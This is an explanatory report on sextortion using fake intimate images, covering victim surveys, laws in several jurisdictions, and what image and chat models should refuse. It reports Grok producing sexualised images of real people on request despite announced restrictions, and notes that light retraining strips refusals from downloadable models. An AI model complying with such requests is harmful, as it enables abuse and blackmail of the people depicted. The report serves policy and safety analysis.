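The most detailed survey evidence comes from Australia. In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever threatened to share an intimate image of them unless they met a demand, such as for money or photos, and 220 (11.3%) said yes.

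Of those 220, 41.4% said the offender had used digitally manipulated material, 50.9% said he hadn't, and 6.8% didn't know. The 41.4% is about 91 people, nearly one in twenty of everyone surveyed.

| | All victims | Offender known only online | Offender met in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | 220 | 142 | 75 |
| Digitally manipulated material | 41.4% | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| First threat in under a day | 45.9% | 57.0% | 25.3% |
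| Demand for money or other valuables | 50.5% | 57.0% | 38.7% |

Manipulated material was more common when the offender was a stranger, but about 24 victims who had met the offender in person also reported it. The rates for boys (37.8%) and girls (43.5%) were too close to show a real difference.

Demands for more intimate material were about as common as demands for money. One victim in five complied, and far more victims sent intimate material (15.5%) than money (5.0%). Of the 20 who sent money, a gift card or something else of value, 13 sent something worth $50 or less.

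"Digitally manipulated" probably covers more than images made with AI. Wolbers and colleagues give the wording of their question about extortion but not the one about manipulation, and they never limit the term to AI. It could include a face pasted on by hand or a real nude edited by the offender. Victims also had to judge for themselves whether an image had been manipulated. A boy who has never posed for a nude knows that a nude of him is fake, but one who sent a real picture may not notice a change to it.

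The same survey also suggests that many victims had not supplied the image. Among respondents who had never shared intimate material with anyone, 6.1% had still experienced sextortion, compared with 25.1% of those who had. Given the sample size, this implies that roughly 85 of the 220 victims had never shared anything. In those cases, the offender must have had a fake, a stolen or secret recording, or nothing at all. The estimate of 85 is close to the 91 victims who reported manipulation, but they may not be the same people, because the researchers didn't check how much the two groups overlapped.

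The sample came from online panels whose members take surveys for rewards, and 23.9% of the eligible people completed the questionnaire. Wolbers and colleagues caution against generalising to the wider community, but suggest that their rate is probably similar to the national rate for this age group. Comparisons within the sample are more reliable than the 11.3% figure.

### Why there is no single figure

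Estimates of how often sextortion of young people involves a false image run from about one case in ten to two in five.

| Source | Cases covered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn and NCMEC, tip-line reports from 2020 to 2023 | Financial sextortion of minors, where the report made the tactic clear | Fabricated sexual images of the child | 11% |
| Thorn's 2025 survey | 285 people who had experienced sextortion as minors | An AI-made nude | 13% |
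| Wolbers and colleagues | 220 victims aged 16 to 18 | Digitally manipulated material | 41% |

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites the lowest figure, which excludes reports that didn't reveal the tactic and has no data after 2023. Thorn's survey asked specifically about AI-made nudes, and 23% of its victims had separately faced someone else's nude passed off as theirs. If some Australian respondents counted such pictures and hand-made edits as manipulated, the wording of the questions could explain much of the gap between 13% and 41%.

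A company that reports a case to a tip line may see both a picture and a threat without knowing whether the child ever sent such a picture. Totals can also mislead. Cybertip.ca processed close to 4,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of children in the year to mid-2024, but that figure counts images and videos, and *AI deepfakes*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, lists incidents at schools alongside sextortion. In the sextortion cases, the Centre saw that offenders mostly wanted money from boys and more images from girls.

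Surveys reach people who told nobody, but they depend on memory, and they can't include the young people who died.

The interviews by Flynn and colleagues show the order of events, which tip-line totals can't. They don't show what share of sextortion cases involve a synthetic image, because everyone in the study had experienced or committed abuse with synthetic images. Four of the 15 victims faced a demand for money, which indicates only how often that abuse came with such a demand in a small group of volunteers. None of the ten offenders mentioned money as a motive, so the study is missing people who do this for a living. Flynn and colleagues also cite a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which over 14% had experienced someone making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. That figure includes images that nobody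 used for blackmail.

News reports favour cases involving deaths, government ministers or very large rings, and they can overstate the numbers. CBS News reported more than 500,000 sextortion reports to NCMEC in a year, but that appears to be NCMEC's 2024 total for the wider category of online enticement. NCMEC counted about 36,000 reports of financial sextortion that year. The same CBS story mentions more than 100,000 reports involving generative AI, but doesn't limit those to sextortion.

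The evidence indicates that a substantial minority of cases involving teenagers now include false images. No comparable estimate exists for adults threatened by their partners. A survey could narrow the range of estimates by asking every victim whether they had ever shared an intimate picture, whether the offender showed them one, and whether it was really of them.

### Fewer traces for investigators

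In forensic science, a trace is something an activity leaves behind, such as a log-in record or a saved file. Investigators use traces to find suspects and then to test whether they did it. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traces of Abuse* that generative AI makes suspects harder to find, although it can leave extra evidence on their own devices.

They start with the older pattern, in which an offender meets someone on a dating platform, moves the conversation to a messaging service, exchanges pictures and then makes his demand. Most victims in an earlier study they cite had contact with the offender on at least two platforms. In the Australian survey, half of the victims who had met the offender online also said he had asked them to switch platforms. Each platform stores different details about its users, and police can combine them. A long conversation also gives the offender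 time to make a mistake.

An offender who starts from a public photo needs only a way to reach the victim, so he sends fewer messages, possibly on one platform. The image service he used may hold payment records, but police usually need a suspect to know which service to ask. If they can then search his devices, they may find the software, the original photos, copies of the fake or a link to the account that sent it.

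Wyss and colleagues reason from example scenarios and don't measure how many cases police solve. The cases above partly fit their argument. They believe AI has not changed the stage at which the offender asks for payment, and police in Singapore got their leads from the money and the phones. After the letters of early 2024, the police investigated 12 people for supplying bank accounts and SIM cards, and recovered at least S$115,000, some of it apparently from other scams. But they suspected these people of helping syndicates abroad, not of writing the letters. In South Korea, where the Vigilantes had been in contact with victims for years, police still needed 392 days, about 200 search warrants and data from Telegram, which had never before given them such data.

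Fewer traces may make little difference when the offender is abroad. The Alberta officer said that most of the offenders in her cases were outside Canada, which already makes them hard to investigate. Losing those traces probably matters more when the offender is someone the victim knows. If a man secretly records himself with his partner, the room, the file's data or a tattoo can identify him. If he makes a fake from photos that his former partner has posted publicly, anyone with an internet connection could have made it, so she may have no way to prove that he did.

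## How the law treats a threat about an image that may not exist

A prosecutor who can't find an image, or who knows that none exists, needs a law that punishes the threat itself. Ordinary blackmail law already does this for some demands. Several legislatures have added offences for threats about intimate images, and these differ on whether the image must exist and whether a threat to create one counts. Three examples bring out the differences:

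- *The bluff.* A stranger tells a man that he recorded him through his webcam and will send the video to his contacts unless he pays. There is no recording.
- *The threat to create.* A man tells a woman that he will make a false nude of her unless she goes out with him. He hasn't made one, and he doesn't mention showing it to anyone.
- *The admitted fake.* A man sends a teacher a false nude of herself. He tells her he knows it is fake and will send it to her colleagues anyway unless she pays.

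### Blackmail and extortion

In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand "with menaces", made to gain something or to cause someone a loss. Menaces can be threats of almost anything unpleasant, so the offence doesn't depend on images. The stranger with no recording and the man who threatens the teacher are both guilty once they make the demand, even if nobody pays. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

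The man who wants a date isn't guilty of blackmail, because the Act limits gain and loss to money and other property.

US federal law covers a broader range of demands. It criminalizes interstate threats to injure someone's reputation when they are made to extort money or any other "thing of value". In *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a sexual relationship can be a thing of value. But the threat has to concern reputation or property, and the teacher's blackmailer could argue that a picture everyone knows is fake injures neither.

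Laws specific to images add least when the offender wants money, and most when he wants sex, control or nothing. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, noted in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) that people also threaten to share intimate images for a laugh or to stop someone reporting abuse.

### England and Wales

Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to threaten to share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, someone in an intimate state. The offender must intend to make that person, or someone who knows them, fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether they will fear this. The offender doesn't have to demand anything. The maximum sentence is two years.

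Under subsection (7), prosecutors don't have to prove that the image exists or, if it does, that it shows anyone in an intimate state. It is therefore no defence that the offender only had a holiday photo.

In 2021 Parliament extended an older offence of disclosing private sexual images to cover threats, and the UK government explained that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove the image existed. But that offence required an intention to cause distress, which an offender who only wanted money could deny. It also excluded images that were sexual only because they had been altered, which left out most fake nudes. The Law Commission recommended an offence without these limits, covering implied and conditional threats and threats the offender couldn't carry out. The resulting offence, section 66B, took effect on 31 January 2024, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*.

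The section also covers the admitted fake, even if the teacher is told it is fake, because a computer-made image counts if it appears to be a photograph. An obvious cartoon would not count. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* restates that definition in a schedule that was not yet in force in July 2026, and does not change the threat offence.

Section 66B covers threats to share an intimate image but not threats to create one. The man would be guilty under it if he threatened to make the picture and send it to the woman's friends, since the image needn't exist yet, but not if he threatened only to make it. Harassment law could still apply if he kept threatening her. Making a false intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since February 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), ministers brought those offences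 into force after the controversy over sexualised images made with Grok, the AI tool on X.

### The United States

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has separate threat offences for real images and for what it calls digital forgeries. In both, the offender must threaten to commit the Act's offence of publishing such an image online, and must do so to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress.

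| Threat to publish | Maximum sentence, adult victim | Maximum sentence, victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A real intimate image | 2 years | 3 years |
| A digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

The Act has no clause on whether the image must exist. The bluff probably counts, because a person can threaten a crime he has no means of committing. A defence lawyer could reply that the publication offence depends on facts about a particular picture, such as whether the person in it had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that there are no such facts about a picture that doesn't exist. The clause in section 66B rules out that argument in England and Wales.

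The division into two offences also creates a problem when an offender has only a fake image but tells the victim that it is real and threatens to publish it. The Act does not specify whether the charge depends on what he said or on the image he has, and the prison terms for the two offences differ by six months.

The Act covers a threat to make a forgery and post it online, because that is a threat to publish. It doesn't cover a threat only to make a forgery, since the Act doesn't forbid making one.

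For the admitted fake, the result depends on whether the picture is a digital forgery, meaning that a reasonable person looking at it as a whole could not tell it from a genuine one. Privately admitting to the teacher that the picture is fake doesn't make it any less convincing. If the picture is prominently labeled as made by software, the man could argue that it isn't a forgery.

The Act also doesn't define "publish", so in an ordinary sextortion case a court would have to decide whether messaging a picture to the victim's parents counts. Its publication offences exclude material that counts as child pornography under federal law. Read literally, that means the Act's threat offences don't cover threats to publish the most explicit images of children, and prosecutors would have to use extortion and child exploitation laws instead.

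State law fills some gaps. Every state has some law against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of these laws don't cover false images, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

### The European Union

Article 5 of Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires EU member states to punish anyone who threatens to make intimate images public without consent in order to coerce someone into doing, tolerating or refraining from something. It also covers threats to produce or alter such an image and then make it public. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 a victim still has to rely on the laws her own country has already enacted.

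Article 5 has no equivalent of the English rule on proof. The bluff probably counts, because the man faces a demand and a threat of publication. The threat to create an image doesn't count, because the offender has to threaten to make the image public as well as produce it. It is unclear whether the admitted fake counts, because the article covers manipulated images that make it appear that someone is engaged in sexually explicit activities, which may exclude a fake picture of a person simply standing naked. The colleagues in one staff room also might not count as the public.

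Article 5 covers a threat only if it comes with a demand. Zara's case would fall outside it, because the friend who threatened her asked for nothing. Member states can go further than the directive requires.

### New South Wales

In New South Wales, Australia, section 91R of the *Crimes Act 1900* makes it an offence to threaten to distribute an intimate image "whether or not the image exists". The threat can be implied, and prosecutors don't have to show that the victim was afraid. They do have to prove that the offender intended to cause fear, whereas English prosecutors can also rely on recklessness.

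The *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Image and Audio Material) Act 2025* made it an offence to threaten to alter someone's image to make it intimate, or to create a false intimate image of them. The state's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) brought the offence into force on 16 February 2026. The man who wants a date is guilty under this law if he means the woman to fear that he will make the picture, even if he never mentions showing it to anyone. The maximum sentence is three years.

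Whether an image counts as intimate depends on how the offender made it. If he altered an ordinary photo, the result only has to appear to show the person's private parts or a private act. If he generated the whole picture, it must carry an express claim to be genuine, or resemble the real person so closely that someone who knew them would believe it was. An admitted fake made from the teacher's staff photo is covered. A fully generated image is covered if it is convincing, but a visible label marking it as fake could take it outside the law.

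### The results compared

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Bluff | Threat to create | Admitted fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, England and Wales | In force | Yes | No, because a date isn't money or property | Yes |
| Federal extortion law, US | In force | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| Section 66B, England and Wales | In force since January 2024 | Yes, by an express rule | No, unless he also threatens to share | Yes, if it looks like a photo |
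| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | In force since May 2025 | Probably | No, unless he also threatens to publish | Yes, but doubtful with a visible label |
| Article 5, EU | States must comply by June 2027 | Probably | No, unless he also threatens to publish | Unclear |
| Section 91R, New South Wales | Threat to create added in February 2026 | Yes, by an express rule | Yes | Yes for an altered photo; a fully generated one must be convincing |

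In practice, the gap for threats to create an image is narrower than the table suggests. Most offenders who threaten to make a fake also threaten to send it to someone, because that is what frightens the victim, and the image-specific laws then probably apply. The gap remains when an offender threatens only to make and keep the picture, as a way to humiliate or control the victim.

### What courts have done so far

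Known prosecutions for blackmail with false images show little about how a court would sentence someone for a threat alone. Kim Nok-wan's life sentence in South Korea was also for attacking victims in person. The Tel Aviv case had reached only an indictment when the press reported it, and police in Singapore were investigating people suspected of helping the letter writers, not the writers themselves.

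Convictions under the new threat offences will probably undercount these cases. If an offender in England asked for money, prosecutors can charge blackmail instead, which has a maximum sentence seven times as long as that for the threat offence. Charges for making sexual images of a child are also usually more serious than any charge for the threat. So the threat offences should appear most often in cases between people who know each other, which rarely make international news.

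The offender's location matters as much as the charge. The 2026 Act would let English courts try UK nationals who make these threats abroad, but that provision was not yet in force in July 2026. It also won't cover the foreign strangers who commit much of the sextortion for money.

### Should a bare threat be a crime?

The main argument for punishing a bare threat is that it can do harm even if no image exists. Threats to share intimate images are also common. The Law Commission cites a survey by the charity Refuge in which one in 14 adults in England and Wales had experienced one.

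A second reason for the rule in section 66B is that often only the offender knows whether he has a picture. If prosecutors had to prove that it existed, he could escape by deleting it, and a bluffer who never had one could not be convicted. The rule also lets police act on messages alone, which matters more when offenders start from a public photo, because they leave fewer traces.

But the same rule removes a source of corroboration. Without a file, a case may depend on one person's account of a phone call or on a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Implied threats are even harder to prove, because the jury has to decide what an ambiguous remark meant. Prosecutors still have to prove the threat and the offender's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, so weak cases will probably fail. This protects defendants but helps few victims.

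Free-speech objections are strongest in the United States. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, complained that the House had ignored civil-liberties groups and skipped any real revision of the bill. It also treats the signing ceremony as a veiled threat to online services, a worry that concerns the Act's duty on platforms to remove images more than its threat offences. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the bill in its *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), arguing that the First Amendment lets Congress regulate speech integral to crime.

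That defence works well for sextortion, since a demand backed by a threat is extortion whatever is threatened. It works less well for a threat made only to cause distress, with no demand. The Act covers those threats too, and a court would need another ground to uphold that part.

The English law has a more practical defect. Suppose a man sends a colleague an unwanted picture of his genitals, and she replies that she will show it to their employer if he does it again. She has threatened to share an intimate picture of him, and she wants him to believe her. Section 66B allows a defence of reasonable excuse for the basic offence of sharing an image, but not for the offence of threatening to share one. So she might have a defence if she showed the picture, but not for warning him that she would. Prosecutors probably wouldn't charge her, but she shouldn't have to rely on that.

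New South Wales has the same problem. Legal Aid NSW's *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images) Act 2017* points out that the exceptions for recording and distributing images don't extend to threats, though nobody under 16 can be prosecuted without the approval of the state's chief prosecutor. The TAKE IT DOWN Act handles the colleague's case better. It exempts good-faith disclosures made to report unwelcome conduct, and because its threat offences apply only to threats to commit a publication offence, the exemption also protects her warning. Extending the reasonable-excuse defence to threats would protect her in England too, without giving sextortionists a defence.

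### Undressing tools

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it a crime in the UK to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating false intimate images, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. "Tool" includes programs and online services. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was for that use, so a supplier can't avoid liability by describing it as something else. Company directors and managers are liable if they consent to the offence or knowingly allow it.

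A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. This matters for providers of general image models, which can edit photos in many legitimate ways but might also produce a false nude. The offence isn't aimed mainly at these providers, but one that knew its model produced such images and left the safeguards weak would have trouble relying on the defence.

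Parliament has passed a separate offence covering tools for making child sexual abuse images. It carries a maximum sentence of five years but was not yet in force in August 2026.

According to the UK government's overarching factsheet (2026), the 2026 Act lets ministers bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on illegal content online, and require providers to reduce the risk that people use the chatbots to commit certain serious offences. Those offences already include threatening to share an intimate image.

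The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no equivalent ban on tools. Its criminal provisions apply to people who publish intimate images or threaten to, and its civil duties apply to platforms that host them. Lawsuits have targeted some undressing apps. Several states criminalise creating false intimate images, but Ding and colleagues found that these laws don't clearly define who counts as the creator, from model developer to user. The New South Wales offence of creating a false image applies to whoever makes it, and the 2025 Act has no separate offence for supplying the software.

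## What image models should refuse

An image model usually receives a photo and an instruction, with no sign of what the user will do with the result. The stranger who blackmailed Lincoln, for example, sent the demand on WhatsApp, so the software that made the fake nude almost certainly never processed the threat. A model that refuses only when there are signs of blackmail will hardly ever refuse, so its provider needs a rule that can be applied to the photo and instruction alone.

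The simplest rule would be for the model to refuse to sexualise any identifiable real person, whatever reason the user gives. A person is identifiable if someone who knows them would recognise them, whether from a face, a tattoo or a name. Sexualising means making a sexual picture of the person or making an existing picture of them more sexual.

The rule needs to be this strict mainly because the provider can't check the facts that would justify an exception. A user can state any purpose, and offenders will soon learn which ones work. Consent is just as hard to check. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people has an exception for consent, but the consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). A provider can't establish that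 by asking a user to tick a box, and an offender who already has a hold over someone can make her tick it herself.

A fake nude can be used to threaten the person it shows, whatever the user first wanted it for. If a couple makes one for fun, one partner could use it against the other after they separate, as often happens with real pictures.

Once a picture has been shared, the person in it has little power to get it taken down. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which X, over three weeks, removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity but quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, which is still too slow for someone threatened with a same-day deadline.

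Providers can't check the purpose of most other requests either, but a model should still draw a kitchen knife because nearly everyone who asks for that picture is harmless. The best evidence on who asks for sexual pictures of real people comes from Grok.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on X. In December 2025, xAI let it edit photos there too. An offender previously had to find a tool, get a photo, make the image and post it. On X, one public request could do all of this, because Grok posted the result in the same thread. Computer Weekly reported that the group AI Forensics sampled 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire".

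Fontana and colleagues took a later and larger sample. After X turned down their request for official access to its data, they used ten research accounts to check Grok's replies page at random times, and collected about 2 million public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures still loaded in 50,041. The researchers ran these through Qwen3.5, a downloadable model that reads both text and pictures. It flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

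This share covers only conversations that produced an image, so it doesn't show how often Grok refused. It may also be too low. Three researchers tested Qwen3.5 by labelling 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had cleared, and the accuracy figures imply that it missed about one case. If it missed one in every hundred conversations it cleared, it missed several hundred across the whole sample and the true share is closer to 4%, though one miss is very little evidence for that estimate. The December figure of 53% isn't comparable, because it is based on what people were wearing, not on whether anyone had asked to sexualise a real person.

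Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4% of the confirmed cases, for a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and for less clothing or more bare skin in 42.2%. Fewer asked for changes to the person's pose, body or surroundings. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Most targeted a single person, and about four in five of the people targeted appeared to be women. Qwen3.5 classed 22.7% of them as private individuals, but its labels for people's public role were right only 52% of the time, so that share is a rough guess.

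Nine of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases made a fifth of the requests, more than 30 each. A provider could stop much of this by suspending accounts after a few such requests, at least until those people opened new accounts.

The researchers couldn't check consent any better than a provider can, so they looked at how users referred to the person in the picture. In 57 cases the user claimed to be that person, and in 1,469 the user referred to someone else. If the 57 were telling the truth and none of the others had permission, refusing every request would do more good than harm unless each user with consent lost about 26 times as much as each unwilling person suffered. Some users may have had a partner's permission, but even if half of the 1,469 did, each user with consent would still have to lose nearly as much as an unwilling person suffers, and being refused a picture is plainly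 the smaller harm. Private requests may include more consenting couples than public ones on X do.

The study records what Grok, a widely used model, would make when people asked publicly, after its owner had announced restrictions. It doesn't measure sextortion, because it didn't cover private use of Grok, and a blackmailer has little reason to ask in public for an image he plans to use as a threat.

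### Why a nudity filter is too narrow

A nudity filter is a classifier that blocks a finished picture if it detects exposed body parts. In more than half of the confirmed Grok cases, users hadn't asked for less clothing or more bare skin, so a nudity filter would probably have let many of the results through. It also can't distinguish a holiday photo of someone in swimwear from an office photo that a user has edited to look like one.

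A better check compares the result with the original and considers the whole conversation, because a series of edits that each look harmless can add up to a sexual picture. Fontana and colleagues recommend doing this before anything is published. The check will still make mistakes. Their three researchers agreed on most labels but sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. Qwen3.5 also flagged 1,117 conversations that the human check rejected. If Grok had used it to block images automatically, it would have blocked about 2.3% of the conversations that didn't qualify. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. The researchers wanted to miss as little as possible. A provider could tune a check to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more real cases.

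Some pictures can be used to coerce people without being sexual. A fake picture of an embrace could end a marriage or put a young woman in danger from her family. A fake chat screenshot isn't an intimate image, so threatening to share one isn't sextortion on its own, but the screenshot can make a fake nude more believable. Zara's friend could have used one to support his story that she had sent him the pictures.

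| Picture of a real person | What a model can recognise | What it can't know | Who loses if models refuse all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In swimwear or underwear | The clothing, before and after the edit | Whether the person agreed | People trying on clothes |
| In an embrace | That the edit put two people together, and how they are touching | What the picture would mean to their families | Families adding an absent relative to a group photo |
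| In a false chat | The layout of a messaging app, and any name, face or sexual message in it | Whether the user means it as a joke, a film prop or an accusation | Film-makers, comedians, fraud-awareness trainers |

Refusing to put real people in swimwear or underwear seems worth the drawbacks, because the model can recognise the request and those edits were common on X. A provider could allow embraces but refuse kissing and sexual poses. It could also refuse to make fake chats in which sexual messages carry a real person's name or face. Some material that could be used for threats would still get through. A rule strict enough to stop it all would have to cover almost any picture of two people together, since whether a hug is damaging depends on who sees it.

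### Consenting adults, art, medicine and fashion

The flat rule most affects consenting adults, since some of them want sexual pictures of themselves and would harm nobody by having them. A provider could use a live camera to check that the user's face matches the face in the photo. That would stop most strangers, but it wouldn't stop an offender who orders his victim to pass the check, and demands for sexual images are already common in sextortion. Someone could also use the picture for blackmail later. A specialist service for adults might accept those risks and say so, but there is much less reason to accept them in a general model that children, colleagues and former partners all use.

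The rule should be just as strict for people who already sell sexual images of themselves, because agreeing to one picture doesn't mean agreeing to others. Adult performers made up about 6% of the people targeted in the Grok study.

The rule still allows most art, including nudes of invented people, but it does limit satire. Donald Trump was the third most frequently named target in the study, and some users may have seen those pictures as political jokes. An obvious cartoon of a president is of little use for sextortion, and a provider could reasonably allow it. Allowing realistic pictures would be a mistake, because the model would then have to decide which people are powerful enough to be acceptable targets.

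A surgeon may need to show a patient how her body will look after an operation, and the picture may be a nude without being sexual. A public image model can't verify that a user is a surgeon. But surgeons rarely need the patient's face in the picture, and the rule doesn't cover pictures without identifying features. Where the face does matter, a medical software supplier can contract with the clinic and rely on the clinic's consent records.

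Fashion is a harder case, because a shopper who wants to see herself in a bikini and a man who wants to see a colleague in one may send the same request. A shop could show swimwear on an invented body with the shopper's measurements and still let her try on coats and dresses using her own photo. This would be slightly less convenient for her, but that seems justified to protect the colleague.

### How X and the regulators responded

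On 9 January 2026, X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, welcomed the measures but kept open the investigation it had started on 12 January.

The restrictions had gaps from the start. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said the tool would stop undressing real people only where that is illegal, so a woman's protection could depend on where the person editing her picture lived. Ding and colleagues report that journalists found non-subscribers could still reach the same model through the Grok website and app.

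All the images in the study by Fontana and colleagues date from after these changes. The researchers have no earlier sample of their own, so they can't say whether the measures reduced the abuse, but the measures clearly didn't end it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such pictures were still on the service. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users volunteered that the subjects hadn't consented, a fact that a provider normally can't check.

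Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had published no findings on them. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover images that a chatbot makes in private for one user. A blackmailer would be more likely to use Grok in private.

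The European Commission's investigation of X was also still open in December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under EU law, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the risk of child sexual abuse material spreading on X as low. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

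Ding and colleagues mention that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How existing rules compare

X's January measures cover edits to real people's clothing, including some that leave no nudity, but they depend on local law. In April 2025, one large site for sharing downloadable image models went further and banned all content based on the likeness of a real person, living or dead. That rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge what counts as sexual, but it would be too broad for a general image model, since it would also block birthday cards and family portraits.

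The EU's rule falls between the two in scope. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It covers general models as well as dedicated apps, because providers may sell image systems in the EU only if these have adequate technical safeguards, according to Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. But it covers only realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. Most swimwear edits seem to fall outside it, although they can frighten and humiliate someone in much the same way. A provider that did only what the EU requires would therefore still allow many of the edits seen on X.

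Other general models share Grok's weakness. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothing in photos with bikinis. It is hard to say how much worse Grok is without tests that give several models the same requests, which Fontana and colleagues call for.

### Will offenders go elsewhere?

If general models refuse, offenders can turn to dedicated undressing services or run models on their own computers. The services are easy to find. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 count of 55 such apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads in total, though people may have downloaded some of them for other uses. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing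 sites were still accessible in the EU the day after its ban took effect.

Downloaded models are even harder to control. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a company's refusal rules and usage logs stay on its own servers, and that fairly light retraining can remove the refusals the model itself has learned. When the model-sharing site banned content based on real people, users copied more than 5,000 of its models to another site. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study of three forums where people make sexual fakes, which found that a new US regulation hadn't reduced activity.

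Refusal by one provider won't stop a professional gang. It should matter more when a jealous former partner or a classmate acts on impulse with an assistant already on his phone, though even then it may delay him only briefly.

Moving to another service is still an obstacle for an offender, and the other services depend on companies that can cut them off. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 undressing sites, in which 62 relied on hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let users sign in through Google. In May 2025 a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users closed after a company it depended on cut off its service. Payment companies and app stores can apply similar pressure, and they have a clearer target if the remaining services do little besides undressing people.

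A refusal built into a general model would also disable any undressing service that rents that model from its provider. Some services may do this, but they usually don't say which model they run on, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced it.

No one has measured how much refusal reduces sextortion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks with advisers from more than 30 countries and found that criminals' use of AI for blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how often it happens and how severe it is are limited. When refusals lead offenders to run models on their own computers, investigators also lose the record of requests that a hosted service could have kept. Providers can keep part of that record without making the images by logging the requests they refuse.

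### When nobody asks for an image

When an offender threatens someone with a synthetic image but never makes one, an image model may have no request to refuse. Refusals also don't make the threat much less believable, because other tools can produce such images. An offender who wants help wording the threat would ask a conversational model, which needs its own rules.

A refusal can lead to a threat-only case. An offender who uploads a colleague's photo and is refused a fake nude can still tell her that he has one. The refused request may then be the provider's only trace of the offence.

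## What conversational models should refuse

A blackmail threat has to connect what the offender wants with what he will do if he doesn't get it. Anyone who asks a conversational model to write one must reveal that connection or work to hide it, so the model can often detect what the message is for, which an image model usually can't do with a picture. A provider can therefore make its rule for text narrower than its rule for images and still allow most legitimate requests.

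### What text help could add

An offender who poses as a teenage girl in Canada may have to sound like one for hours. A conversational model could supply the slang, keep track of what the offender has claimed about the girl's school and family, and translate the conversation if the offender and the target share no language.

A model could also help an offender pressure victims. A copied script is enough for the opening demand, but victims then plead, bargain, ask for more time or offer part of the money. A model could tailor each reply, using whatever the victim has revealed. An offender who types every message can keep up only a limited number of these exchanges, and a model that replied on its own would remove that limit.

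Much less is known about how often offenders do any of this. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals use AI for blackmail, but their finding covers content of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of that blackmail involves text. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* reports that criminals use AI to write convincing grooming messages on a large scale. That is a general remark in a news story about company policy, and it doesn't show how well the messages work. Ó Ciardha and colleagues treat fully automated grooming, in which an AI system contacts and grooms children by itself, as a possible future risk.

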